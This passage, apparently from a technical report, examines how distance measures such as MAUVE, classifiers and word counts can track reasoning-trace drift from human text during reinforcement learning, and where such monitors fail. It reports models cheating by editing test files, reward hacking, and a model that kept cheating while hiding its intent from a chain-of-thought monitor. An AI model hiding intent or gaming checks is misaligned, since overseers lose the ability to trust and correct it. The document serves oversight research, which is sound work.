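The adaptive version leads by 0.108 at 160 tokens and trails by 0.060 at 192. Some of this reversal is probably noise from the shrinking samples, which also change the default number of clusters. An overseer should therefore cut human texts and traces to the same length and use the same number of each. Discarding every trace below the cut-off would introduce another bias, because short traces tend to come from easy problems. Comparing chunks from the same part of each text loses fewer traces.

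Formatting could account for much of the distance too. A transcript might contain "x squared plus y squared" where a trace has symbols, and many models add headings and bullet points that a person working alone wouldn't use. Removing the headings and replacing each formula or block of code with a placeholder would make the two collections more comparable. It would also hide any drift in notation, so it makes sense to compute the distance with and without these changes. Programming problems need a separate comparison, since a trace that is mostly code will be far from almost any prose.

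An overseer could test the effect of formatting by splitting the human texts in half, adding a model's typical headings and bullets to one half, and scoring the halves against each other. Any drop below the score for two unaltered halves would come from formatting alone.

### How harder problems can lower the score

A harder set of problems can lower the score even if the model hasn't changed. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer traces on everyday reasoning questions that people more often got wrong.

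Suppose the clusters separate short texts from long ones, and 10 percent of the human texts are long. The model writes long traces for 10 percent of easy problems and 70 percent of hard ones. The table shows how the model's score depends on the problem set.

| Problem set | Short traces | Long traces | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All easy | 90% | 10% | 1 |
| Half easy, half hard | 60% | 40% | 0.83 |
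| All hard | 30% | 70% | 0.32 |

When half the problems are hard, the score is slightly below the 0.845 that GPT-2 Large received with ancestral sampling. When all of them are hard, the score looks like a severe departure from human writing, even though the model responds to each kind of problem exactly as before.

The human texts need the same mix of easy and hard problems as the traces. If people also wrote long texts for 70 percent of hard problems, matching the mix would return the score to 1. Scoring easy and hard problems separately would also work. Difficulty should come from a fixed measure, such as the share of people who solve each problem, because the model's own accuracy changes during training.

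### Comparing people with people

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu et al., 2025), a guide to privacy-preserving synthetic data, recommends starting with a null comparison between two separate parts of the real data. The MAUVE score from this comparison is a practical upper limit for synthetic data scored at the same sample size.

For reasoning traces, the split should be by person. The 236 people in the think-aloud data from Li and colleagues gave nearly six transcripts each on average. Splitting transcripts at random would put most people in both halves, and their personal habits would make the halves look too similar. Splitting by person leaves about 673 transcripts on each side, so the comparison with the model should also use about 673 traces. That is below the minimum of 1,000 texts per side that Pillutla and colleagues recommend. The Game of 24 transcripts would give about 2,470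 per side, but they cover only one kind of arithmetic puzzle.

Comparing two halves of one human corpus doesn't show how much human writing varies between corpora. Suppose two halves of a set of worked solutions have a MAUVE score of 0.96. Against the same solutions, model traces score 0.72, and forum posts by other people on the same problems score 0.70. The traces score well below the two halves, but they are no further from the solutions than another kind of human writing is.

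Human writing may well vary this much. Du and colleagues noticed that solutions varied considerably between their volunteers, while model-written solutions were much more uniform. They suspect this is one reason fine-tuning on the human solutions worked badly. A model trained on 50 human solutions solved about 5 percent of competition problems per attempt, compared with 19 percent after training on 50 traces from Alibaba's QwQ.

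The embedding also affects the baseline. Ponomareva and colleagues say that stronger embeddings widen the gap between the human-against-human score and the synthetic-against-human score. An overseer who changes the embedding therefore has to measure both scores again.

### When distance and legibility disagree

Even a reliable distance between model text and human text doesn't show how easy the model text is to read. The best-known case where the two measures disagree involves contrastive search, which avoids repetition by penalizing candidate tokens that are too similar to the text so far. *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) compares it with contrastive decoding, which favors tokens to which a large model assigns a much higher probability than a small one does. Both methods used GPT-2 XL to continue news, Wikipedia articles and stories.

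| Text | MAUVE, contrastive search | MAUVE, contrastive decoding | Raters preferring search | Raters preferring decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.841 | 0.922 | 68.5% | 29.5% |
| Wikipedia | 0.780 | 0.915 | 65.0% | 33.0% |
| Stories | 0.847 | 0.932 | 67.0% | 32.0% |

Four native speakers compared pairs of continuations for 150 prompts. In each pair, they chose the text that a human was more likely to have written, considering its coherence, fluency and content. MAUVE also measures human-likeness, but across the whole collection, so a lack of variety lowers the score even though it is hard to see in a single pair.

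Su and Xu conclude that MAUVE does not accurately reflect human preferences. They computed the scores from only the first 128 tokens of each text, fewer than Pillutla and colleagues recommend, and used only four raters. Still, the gaps are large and in the same direction for all three kinds of text, which is enough to show that a falling score doesn't always mean worse text.

The same can happen with shorthand. DeepSeek-V3.2's "Dg" for "Dog" is unlike ordinary prose, but a reader who knows the puzzle can follow it. Du and colleagues also removed the ten most common reasoning phrases, such as "but wait", from QwQ's traces. A model trained on the edited traces solved 18.7 percent of problems per attempt, compared with 19.3 percent for one trained on the originals. Because these phrases are frequent, removing them could shift a distance, but it barely affected how useful the traces were for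 training.

Fluent text can also hide errors. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, people's reasoning became incoherent and showed more awareness of their own limits when they got a problem wrong, while models' incorrect traces stayed highly coherent. A reader who treats hesitation and confusion as signs of error, as they might with a student, would miss many of the models' mistakes.

### Whether a weaker model can use the trace

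Distances between collections also don't depend on which trace belongs to which problem. If an overseer shuffled the traces so that a geometry problem came with the reasoning for an algebra problem, every distance would stay the same, even though the traces would be useless to anyone trying to check the answers.

Roytburg and colleagues measure whether a trace helps a weaker model solve the problem, whereas Jose's legibility scores came from a grader that rated the text. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. They then gave two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, longer and longer openings of correct traces and had them finish the problems. First-order transfer utility is the small models' accuracy averaged over all the openings. A second-order version measures how evenly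 the gains are spread through the trace, so a trace with all its useful content in one place scores low.

The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81 percent of problems but came 11th of 12 on first-order transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking came first and DeepSeek-R1 third, each with 70 percent accuracy. More accurate models tended to have somewhat less useful traces, with a rank correlation of −0.39.

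Trace length correlated with transfer utility at 0.68, so longer traces may simply give the small models more help. But after a correction for length, the ranking still correlated with the original at 0.73. Removing openings that already contained the answer also left the rankings similar, with an average correlation of 0.84.

The researchers then asked small models to judge whether whole traces were correct. On mathematics problems where a larger model had inserted an error, Phi-3-Mini's precision (the share of flagged traces that were wrong) had a correlation of 0.90 with transfer utility, or 0.84 after a correction for length. With naturally occurring errors, the correction reduced the correlation from 0.87 to 0.48. On science questions with inserted errors, the correlation disappeared, probably because the small models lacked the facts they needed.

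These results bear directly on whether a cheap monitor can follow a stronger model, which a distance from human text can't establish. GPT-OSS-120B's traces are concise, so they might even look closer to terse human solutions than DeepSeek-R1's. But each correlation is based on only about a dozen models, and none of the tests involved human readers. Because transfer utility was computed from correct traces, it is weak evidence by itself of how well a monitor would catch deliberate deception.

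### Whether the answer depends on the trace

A trace can be easy to follow and still have little to do with the model's answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used two measures to test this during outcome-based reinforcement learning.

The first is causal importance. The researchers cut a trace of T tokens after token k and make the model answer immediately. Let pₖ be the probability it then gives to its final answer, and p_T the probability after the whole trace. Causal importance is the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two:

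CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here each probability stands for a two-way distribution between the final answer and anything else. If the model gives its final answer a probability of 0.9 at the start and 0.95 at the end, the divergence is about 0.005. If the probability is still 0.1 at some point in the trace, the divergence at that point is about 0.43. A value near zero means the answer was effectively settled before the model wrote its reasoning.

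The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether the trace leads a reader to one answer. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and have GPT-4o-mini solve the problem twice, once with the question and once with only the trace. The trace scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because a trace can pass without containing every necessary step.

Yu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 tasks, including puzzles, geometry and matrix operations. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On one matrix task, accuracy improved while the traces became shorter, giving general plans without the intermediate results.

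To check whether the model needed its traces, the researchers trained another copy to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the version with traces was on average 5 points less accurate than the one without, but on the others it was 18 points more accurate. So the model probably didn't need the reasoning it wrote for the first group.

A distance would not detect this if the wording stayed ordinary, because a general plan in plain English could be close to human text even if the model had already chosen its answer. The two new measures would detect it because they test what happens to an answer when part of the trace or the question is removed.

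On eight of the worst tasks, fine-tuning the model on 64 traces by OpenAI's o3-mini before reinforcement learning improved both measures. After reinforcement learning, causal importance was about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency was about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Adding either measure to the reward also improved both without reducing accuracy, though the training was then no longer purely outcome-based.

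The main experiments used a small model on tasks that it could often learn without writing out its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues argue that long chains of dependent steps must pass through the trace, but their argument applies to harder problems than these. The results therefore show that outcome rewards alone don't prevent a model from ignoring its trace, but not that large reasoning models do so.

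## Whether repeated scores can reveal gradual drift

An overseer watching a training run needs to know whether the model's text is moving further from human text, which is easier to determine than how far away it is. Nobody seems to have published a study that tracks MAUVE or a similar measure on reasoning traces across the checkpoints of a reinforcement-learning run. This is probably in part because developers rarely release many checkpoints from one run. Any account of how these scores would change during a run is therefore an inference from shorter texts, related measurements and arithmetic.

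### The nearest studies

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, come closest. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which here means outcome-based training in which a program checks the answers. They define drift as a KL divergence averaged over prompts x:

drift(Q) = average over x of KL(P(· | x) ‖ Q(· | x))

P and Q are the human and model distributions over a trace together with its final answer. Nobody can compute P, so the experiments measure legibility instead.

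Sullivan and Koller trained three small models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, on grade-school mathematics, using either reinforcement learning with outcome rewards or fine-tuning on worked solutions. Three other small models then read increasingly long openings of each trace, without seeing the question, and predicted the trace's final answer. For Llama and Gemma, these predictions were less accurate on traces from reinforcement learning. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering, so Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift appears when a model has to discover new behavior.

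The experiment is limited evidence of drift because a terse trace gives less help to a reader who can't see the question, even if its English is perfect. The experiment also compares two kinds of training, so it doesn't show how traces changed over time.

Llama and Gemma models trained with outcome rewards had more trouble than fine-tuned ones following traces from runs that differed from their own only in random seed. This result matters more for monitoring because, if each run drifts in its own direction, a list of odd words from one run may miss the changes in another, which favors measures that don't need a list.

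Sullivan and Koller also prove that outcome rewards allow unlimited drift, but this is less alarming than it sounds, because drift can be infinite even when a model writes clearly. In the earlier backtracking example, KL(P‖Q) is infinite for any model that backtracks in every trace. A further proof shows that limiting drift limits the achievable reward. But the definition of drift includes the final answer, and people sometimes answer wrongly, so a model that is always right is infinitely far from them even if its reasoning is easy to follow.

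In *Measuring the Measuring Tools*, Kour, Ackerman and colleagues (2022) tracked distances over time as a model's text moved toward the reference text rather than away from it. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on news headlines, 1,000 at a time, and after each round compared about 1,000 generated headlines with real ones. MAUVE and most other measures showed the generated headlines gradually getting closer to the real ones. A word-count measure tracked this change less well, and a measure based on how word frequencies fall off with rank moved in the wrong direction.

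*Beyond SFT-to-RL* (2026) embeds reasoning text from several checkpoints, but the checkpoints predate reinforcement learning and the comparison text is by Google's Gemini. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* studies how more reinforcement learning affects monitors' ability to use traces, not the traces' distance to human text.

Drift may be small. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on mathematics substantially shifted its internal representations and output, while reinforcement learning on the same kind of problems largely preserved them.

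### A monitoring procedure

The setup should hold everything constant except the checkpoint:

1. Give every checkpoint the same problems, with the same decoding settings and serving software, and take one trace per problem in each batch.
2. Remove the final answer, as *Beyond SFT-to-RL* does, so that a stock closing phrase can't dominate the vector. Cut traces and human texts into chunks of equal length and embed them all with one frozen model.
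3. Sort the vectors into one shared set of clusters, formed from the human texts and equal numbers of traces from every checkpoint.
4. Draw several batches per checkpoint with new random seeds.
5. Record the Jensen-Shannon divergence or frontier integral as well as MAUVE, and keep the sample sizes and settings with the scores, as Ponomareva and colleagues recommend for any published MAUVE result.

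Using the same problems for both checkpoints controls for topic and also reduces sampling noise in the comparison. Two traces on one problem will often fall into the same cluster, so the checkpoints share part of the noise, and that part cancels when the overseer subtracts one score from the other.

#### Testing for a difference

A permutation test can show whether a later checkpoint lies further from the reference than an earlier one. The overseer first computes the difference between the two checkpoints' divergences from the reference. Then, for each problem, the overseer swaps the two checkpoints' traces with probability one half, and computes the difference again after going through all the problems. The overseer repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions that give a difference at least as large as the original one.

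*Does a Large Language Model Really Speak in Human-Like Language?* (2025) applies the same principle to paired texts by randomly flipping the sign of each pair's difference. If a batch contains several traces per problem, all the traces for a problem should be swapped together.

This test would miss changes that don't move the traces further from human text, but a direct comparison of the two checkpoints could detect them. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) makes this kind of comparison to find out which model an online service is running. It uses maximum mean discrepancy with kernels that compare strings, which makes it sensitive to differences in wording that an embedding might miss. A significant result would show that the traces had changed, but not whether they had moved further from human text, so the overseer needs both tests.

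#### Planting changes of known size

A flat series of scores is reassuring only if the procedure would have detected a change. An overseer can check this by altering, for example, 1, 2 and 5 percent of an early checkpoint's traces and running the full procedure on each altered batch. Repeating this shows how large a change must be before the procedure detects it most of the time.

Kour and colleagues built a similar test by mixing two collections of short user messages in 12 proportions, about 9 percentage points apart. They checked how often each measure gave a larger distance to the pair of mixtures whose proportions differed more. With only 100 messages per mixture, MAUVE was right 89 percent of the time for one pair of collections and 98 percent for another. For the same two pairs, the Fréchet distance was right 81 and 90 percent of the time, and simple word counts were right 85 and 94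 percent of the time.

These results are encouraging, but the collections covered different subjects, such as banking and general requests, and embeddings represent subject well. For reasoning traces, the planted changes should be in wording, such as foreign words, missing articles, abbreviations or repeated phrases. An overseer should also plant them at different points in the trace, because some embeddings give more weight to one end of a text.

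#### Correcting for many tests

If an overseer tests 50 checkpoints at the usual 5 percent level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 92 percent, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a checkpoint would need a p-value below 0.001 to be flagged. With six measures per checkpoint there are 300 tests, and the limit drops to about 0.00017. A permutation test with 1,000 permutations can't produce a p-value that low, so the overseer would need at least 6,000.

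In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) use this correction to detect when a provider has replaced a model. They score texts on features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary and test whether each feature's distribution has changed. These simple features were enough to tell several OpenAI models apart.

Bonferroni requires the number of tests in advance, which is awkward for a training run of unknown length. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, avoid this with a running total that starts at 1. Each text receives a behavior score, b for the original model and b′ for the new one. A small neural network φ, trained on earlier batches to separate the two models' scores, determines the next multiplier:

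multiplier = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

The total grows when the network distinguishes the models on new prompts. If the difference between the models stays within the tolerance ε, the total has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, so the overseer can check the total after every batch and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

In tests on toxicity, Richter and colleagues detected nearly 80 percent of even the least altered models, with false alarms below 5 percent. The method needs a score for each text, so it works better with a legibility grade or the share of foreign words than with a distance between collections. The tolerance is also useful for reasoning traces, because some change in wording is normal during training.

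### How small a change would show

Suppose a checkpoint's histogram matches the human one exactly, and then 1 percent of its traces move to a cluster with no human text. The equal mixture M puts 0.5 percent in that cluster, so

KL(P‖M) = ln(1/0.995) ≈ 0.0050

KL(Q‖M) = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.995) + 0.01 ln 2 ≈ 0.0019

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their mixture, is about 0.0035. Sampling noise gives the measured divergence a standard deviation of about √(2(k − 1))/(4n), where k is the number of clusters and n is the number of texts in each sample. For 500 clusters, that is 0.0016 with 5,000 texts in each sample and 0.008 with 1,000.

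| Traces in the new cluster | Rise in divergence | Rise relative to noise, 5,000 texts | Rise relative to noise, 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0035 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 2% | 0.0070 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 0.0176 | 11 | 2.2 |

With 1,000 texts, the 1 percent change would be undetectable. Using 100 clusters, the software's default for that sample size, would reduce the noise to 0.0035, which equals the rise in divergence, but ten strange traces might then not form their own cluster. If they instead joined an average cluster, which holds 0.2 percent of the human texts, the divergence would rise by only about 0.002.

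The table slightly overstates what a comparison between two checkpoints can detect, because both scores are noisy. If the checkpoints use the same 5,000 human texts but have independent traces, the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.0019, and the 1 percent change is 1.8 times that. Four batches per checkpoint would halve the noise and make the change fairly clear.

Gradual drift is easier to detect from a whole series than from neighboring checkpoints. Suppose the share of strange traces rises steadily from 0 to 1 percent over 21 checkpoints, each with one batch of 5,000 traces. The drift would change the score by less than 0.0002 between neighboring checkpoints, a tenth of the noise. But a straight line fitted through all 21 scores would have a slope about 3.5 times its standard error. The overseer can get a p-value for the slope by shuffling the order of the checkpoints within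 each problem and refitting the line.

The individual clusters are even more informative, because the total divergence adds up noise from all 500 and only one has changed. With 5,000 traces, that cluster would contain about 50 traces and no human text, which almost never happens by chance. With 1,000 traces, it would contain about ten. Ten texts in one cluster would all come from the model by chance about once in 1,000 times, which is weak evidence when there are 500 clusters to check.

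#### Odd words in every trace

If every trace picks up a few odd words but stays in the same cluster, the histogram doesn't change and neither does the divergence, even though the wording has changed across the whole collection. Scoring more traces or batches won't reveal this drift. GPT-5.3-Codex's foreign words, at about one token in 180, could well go undetected this way.

Maximum mean discrepancy might detect the change because it can register a small shift in the average embedding. But if the odd words barely affect the embeddings, no distance computed from those embeddings will reveal the change.

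#### Traces that start near the floor

A series can also be flat because the traces were too far from the reference from the start. Suppose the two histograms share 10 percent of their mass at the start of training and 5 percent later, with the rest in separate clusters. MAUVE falls from 0.0076 to 0.0055, which would be invisible on a plot from 0 to 1. The Jensen-Shannon divergence rises from 0.624 to 0.658, a change ten times as large as in the 1 percent example. Once the overlap disappears, both measures stop changing. The Fréchet distance can still rise, because it depends on how far apart the vectors are.

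Scores this low do occur. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) compares two text generators with web text, using 5,000 samples on each side, and all their MAUVE scores lie between 0.0096 and 0.0142. If the histograms had the simple form above, the lowest and highest scores would correspond to overlaps of about 14 and 20 percent, a much more noticeable difference than the one between the scores themselves.

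A mismatched reference can have a similar effect. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) tests ways of stopping repetitive loops and scores the resulting stories, dialogue and structured text against Wikipedia articles. The scores run from 0.062 to 0.095, and the paper uses them only to rank the methods. With 293 texts per comparison, even that ranking is uncertain.

At the other extreme, *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports scores of 0.95 to 0.97 for base models, without further training, when they imitate messages people wrote on Reddit or to chatbots. Two samples of human text would score about as high at the default settings. Traces could also start near the top if the reference were similar to them, and the first changes would then barely lower MAUVE. An overseer should therefore check the starting score before choosing which measure to plot.

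### What fixed settings cancel

Some weaknesses that make a single score hard to interpret matter much less in a series of scores. The scaling constant and the smoothing method affect the size of a MAUVE score, but they can't create a trend if they stay the same. The average sampling noise is also nearly constant while the histograms are close. A stable difference in subject or formatting between traces and human texts raises every distance but doesn't itself create a trend.

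Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) found in *SOL* that, for the same model and dataset, MAUVE changed with the number of samples and clusters. With the default rule, it had not stabilized even at 5,000 samples. This is a serious problem for comparing published scores, but less so for a series that always uses the same sample and cluster counts.

Comparing scores over time does not cancel every source of error. The Fréchet distance's bias depends on how varied the traces are, so it can change during training even when the sample size doesn't. A difference in subject or formatting can also hide drift if it is large enough to put MAUVE near its floor, where the score has little room to fall.

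If the embedding or clusters don't reflect a change in wording, the measure will miss it at every checkpoint, even with fixed settings. If traces grow longer, truncation removes more of their text, and the extra length can itself raise or lower the scores, depending on the measure.

The model can also change its approach to the same problems. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) followed a model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math family that can solve problems in either code or ordinary language. On one set of science and mathematics problems, it gradually stopped using code during reinforcement learning. The distance between its output and human prose would probably have fallen. That would correctly reflect the change in the text, but it would not show that the model's reasoning had improved or that its language had become clearer.

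*SOL* preserves some of the information lost when a whole text becomes one vector. It keeps the vectors of all the tokens, so each text is a cloud of points. To compare two collections of clouds, it projects the points onto many random lines, sorts the projected values in each text, and measures how far apart the two collections of sorted values lie. When Kornhardt and colleagues replaced tokens at the start of texts with random ones, *SOL* detected the change but MAUVE with last-token vectors did not.

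Averaging the token vectors also solved that problem for MAUVE, but it left the score close to zero once a special marker token replaced or interrupted the normal text at a rate of 10 percent. The score therefore couldn't distinguish moderate from severe damage. *SOL* looks promising for long traces, but it depends on one embedding model and its input limit, and a small share of odd tokens may have little effect among thousands of others.

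### Simpler detectors

Counting non-Latin tokens takes almost no computation and is far more sensitive than any of the distances to foreign words in non-Latin scripts. A batch of 100 traces with 2,000 tokens each would contain about 32 such tokens at GPT-5's rate and about 1,100 at GPT-5.3-Codex's. The count would miss French or Spanish words, and it needs an allowance for Greek letters in mathematics.

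Word-frequency ratios cover more cases. Suppose 5,000 traces contain ten million tokens, and a word rises from 5 to 15 uses per million. Its count rises from 50 to 150, an increase of about seven times the expected noise, which is significant even after correcting for tests on 50,000 words. Counting the traces that contain the word is safer, because one trace may repeat it many times. Comparing with an early checkpoint on the same problems also avoids flagging ordinary mathematical terms. Frequency ratios would have flagged "watchers" and "scoreboard" as o3 used them more often, but they wouldn't have revealed the words' new meanings.

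#### Perplexity under a fixed model

Odd text should raise perplexity under a model trained on human writing. If one token in 180 is foreign and each has a log-probability 9 nats lower than an ordinary token's, average perplexity rises by about 5 percent. But reinforcement learning can lower perplexity at the same time. Nguyen and colleagues scored responses from successive checkpoints under the original base model and found that they became more probable as training went on. The trained model also gave less and less probability to the base model's own responses, including correct ones, so the traces were narrowing toward responses that were already probable under the base model.

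*SOL* gives the reason why the two effects can cancel. The average log-loss of generated text under a fixed model R is

average log-loss = entropy of Q + KL(Q‖R)

The first term falls if the model's text becomes less varied, and the second rises if the text becomes less like R's. Perplexity depends only on the sum, so it can stay flat while both terms change. When Kornhardt and colleagues replaced more and more of a sample with copies of one text, perplexity improved. Recording the most surprising tokens and traces, as well as the average, would reduce this problem.

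#### Classifiers and model judges

A classifier trained to separate human text from traces may be almost perfect at the start because of formatting alone, in which case its accuracy can barely rise if the traces drift further. A better approach is to train it to separate traces from an early checkpoint and a later one, then test it on new problems. Its accuracy should be 50 percent if nothing has changed.

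This classifier is better at detecting a small change in every trace than a large change in a few, which is almost the reverse of the cluster divergence. If 1 percent of traces become gibberish and the rest stay the same, even a perfect classifier reaches only 50.5 percent accuracy. That is 0.5 points above chance, less than the 0.7 points of noise on 5,000 test traces. But if every 2,000-token trace contains about 11 foreign words instead of almost none, accuracy could approach 100 percent.

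A classifier has to be retrained on each new checkpoint, because one trained on old differences may miss new ones. The distance between collections is a poor predictor of when the classifier will fail. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested detectors of AI-written text on output from unfamiliar models and found only weak, negative correlations (−0.37 and −0.32) between the Fréchet distance and the detectors' loss of accuracy.

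Using a model to judge legibility comes closest to measuring what an overseer wants to know, because the model can read each trace in context and detect when a word has taken on a new meaning. But it has to read about ten million tokens per checkpoint in this example, and its grades depend on the prompt and on which model is the judge. Roytburg and colleagues point out that studies define legibility inconsistently and often rely on strong models or people as readers, so a high grade may not mean that a cheap monitor can follow the trace.

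The table summarizes what each detector would probably show. Its entries are inferences, not test results.

| Detector | 1% of traces become gibberish | A few foreign words in every trace | Traces settle on one plain template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence between clusters | Borderline with 5,000 traces | No change if traces stay in their clusters | A rise if the clusters separate the template |
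| Non-Latin token share | A rise only if the gibberish contains such tokens | A clear rise for non-Latin scripts | No change |
| Word-frequency ratios | A rise if particular words recur | A rise if particular words recur | A rise for the template's stock phrases |
| Perplexity under a fixed model | Clear outliers among single traces | A small rise | A fall, which could look like improvement |
| Classifier between checkpoints | Accuracy barely above 50% | High accuracy | High accuracy |
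| Model judging legibility | Low grades for the affected traces | Perhaps no change if the words make sense | Probably no change |

The counts take little compute, so the overseer should run them at every checkpoint. A distance is worth adding to detect changes that no one listed in advance, and a model judge can then read the traces that the other detectors flag. If the counts rise while the distance stays flat, the overseer should investigate the rise and not take the flat distance as evidence that nothing is wrong.

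### Training on the distance

If a distance can detect a move away from human text, a developer might want to reward the model for keeping it small. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, do something close to this, though not for reasoning traces. DAIR.AI's summary presents the same work under the title *RLVR Meets Human Likeness*. The researchers train a second model, a discriminator, to tell human-written outputs from generated ones. The generator's reward is

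reward = correctness × D

Correctness is 0 or 1, and D is the discriminator's probability that a person wrote the output. An incorrect answer gets zero reward, however human it looks. The discriminator keeps learning during training, so a feature that appears unusually often in the generator's outputs soon lowers the reward.

This reward is closely related to the divergences behind MAUVE. An ideal discriminator gives an output the probability P/(P + Q), where P and Q are its probabilities under the human and model distributions. Averaged over the model's outputs, that is

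Σ PQ / (P + Q)

The sum is 0.5 when the distributions match and 0 when they don't overlap, so maximizing it minimizes a divergence between human and model outputs. For the backtracking example, with P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.7, 0.3), the sum is about 0.479.

The method worked well on the properties that the researchers measured. In bug fixing, accuracy rose from 50 to 65 percent while the edits stayed about as small as human ones. Training on correctness alone led the model to rewrite whole programs. In an arithmetic task where the model could cheat by changing the test file, true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 percent and the cheating rate ended at about 1 percent. With a KL penalty, which is used to keep a model near its starting point, the cheating rate was above 96 percent, because a cheating answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one.

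However, the discriminator never read the reasoning. The researchers removed the traces from the bug-fixing and arithmetic outputs before passing them to the discriminator, and the model wrote no trace in the story-writing task. The results show that rewarding human-likeness can shape final outputs, but they don't show that it keeps traces readable.

The story-writing task also shows how such a reward can go wrong. When the discriminator received full stories, it relied heavily on length, and the generator's stories swung between longer and shorter during training. Damani and colleagues got steadier results by giving the discriminator summaries of plot, style and tone instead of the full stories. *Echo-N1* (2025) reports severe reward hacking after rewarding a conversational model for text that a classifier labeled as human.

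Training on a measure makes it a weaker warning of drift, because training then reinforces anything that improves the score. When the measure is not part of the reward, the model gains nothing from exploiting its gaps, so a good score is some evidence that the traces resemble human text. With GPT-2's last-token vectors, a trace could score well by ending in a natural-sounding sentence, even if the middle was gibberish. With clusters, odd wording would not lower the score as long as the trace stayed in a human cluster. Gaps that might only occasionally have let drift past an early monitor would become the easiest places for it to continue.

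Baker and colleagues saw something similar when they penalized a model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its traces. After enough training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed its intent. A human-likeness reward could have the same effect by favoring fluent traces over honest ones.

A discriminator that keeps learning is harder to exploit than a fixed distance, but it can't also be used to detect drift. If training succeeds, the discriminator assigns a probability near one half to both human and model outputs, even if they differ in ways it can't detect. Keeping a second embedding and reference corpus out of training would help, though the two distances are likely to miss some of the same differences. Choosing among checkpoints by their distance also applies a little optimization pressure. Developers who use a distance for training or checkpoint selection should use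 a different kind of check to decide whether the reasoning is still readable, such as whether a weaker model can use the trace.
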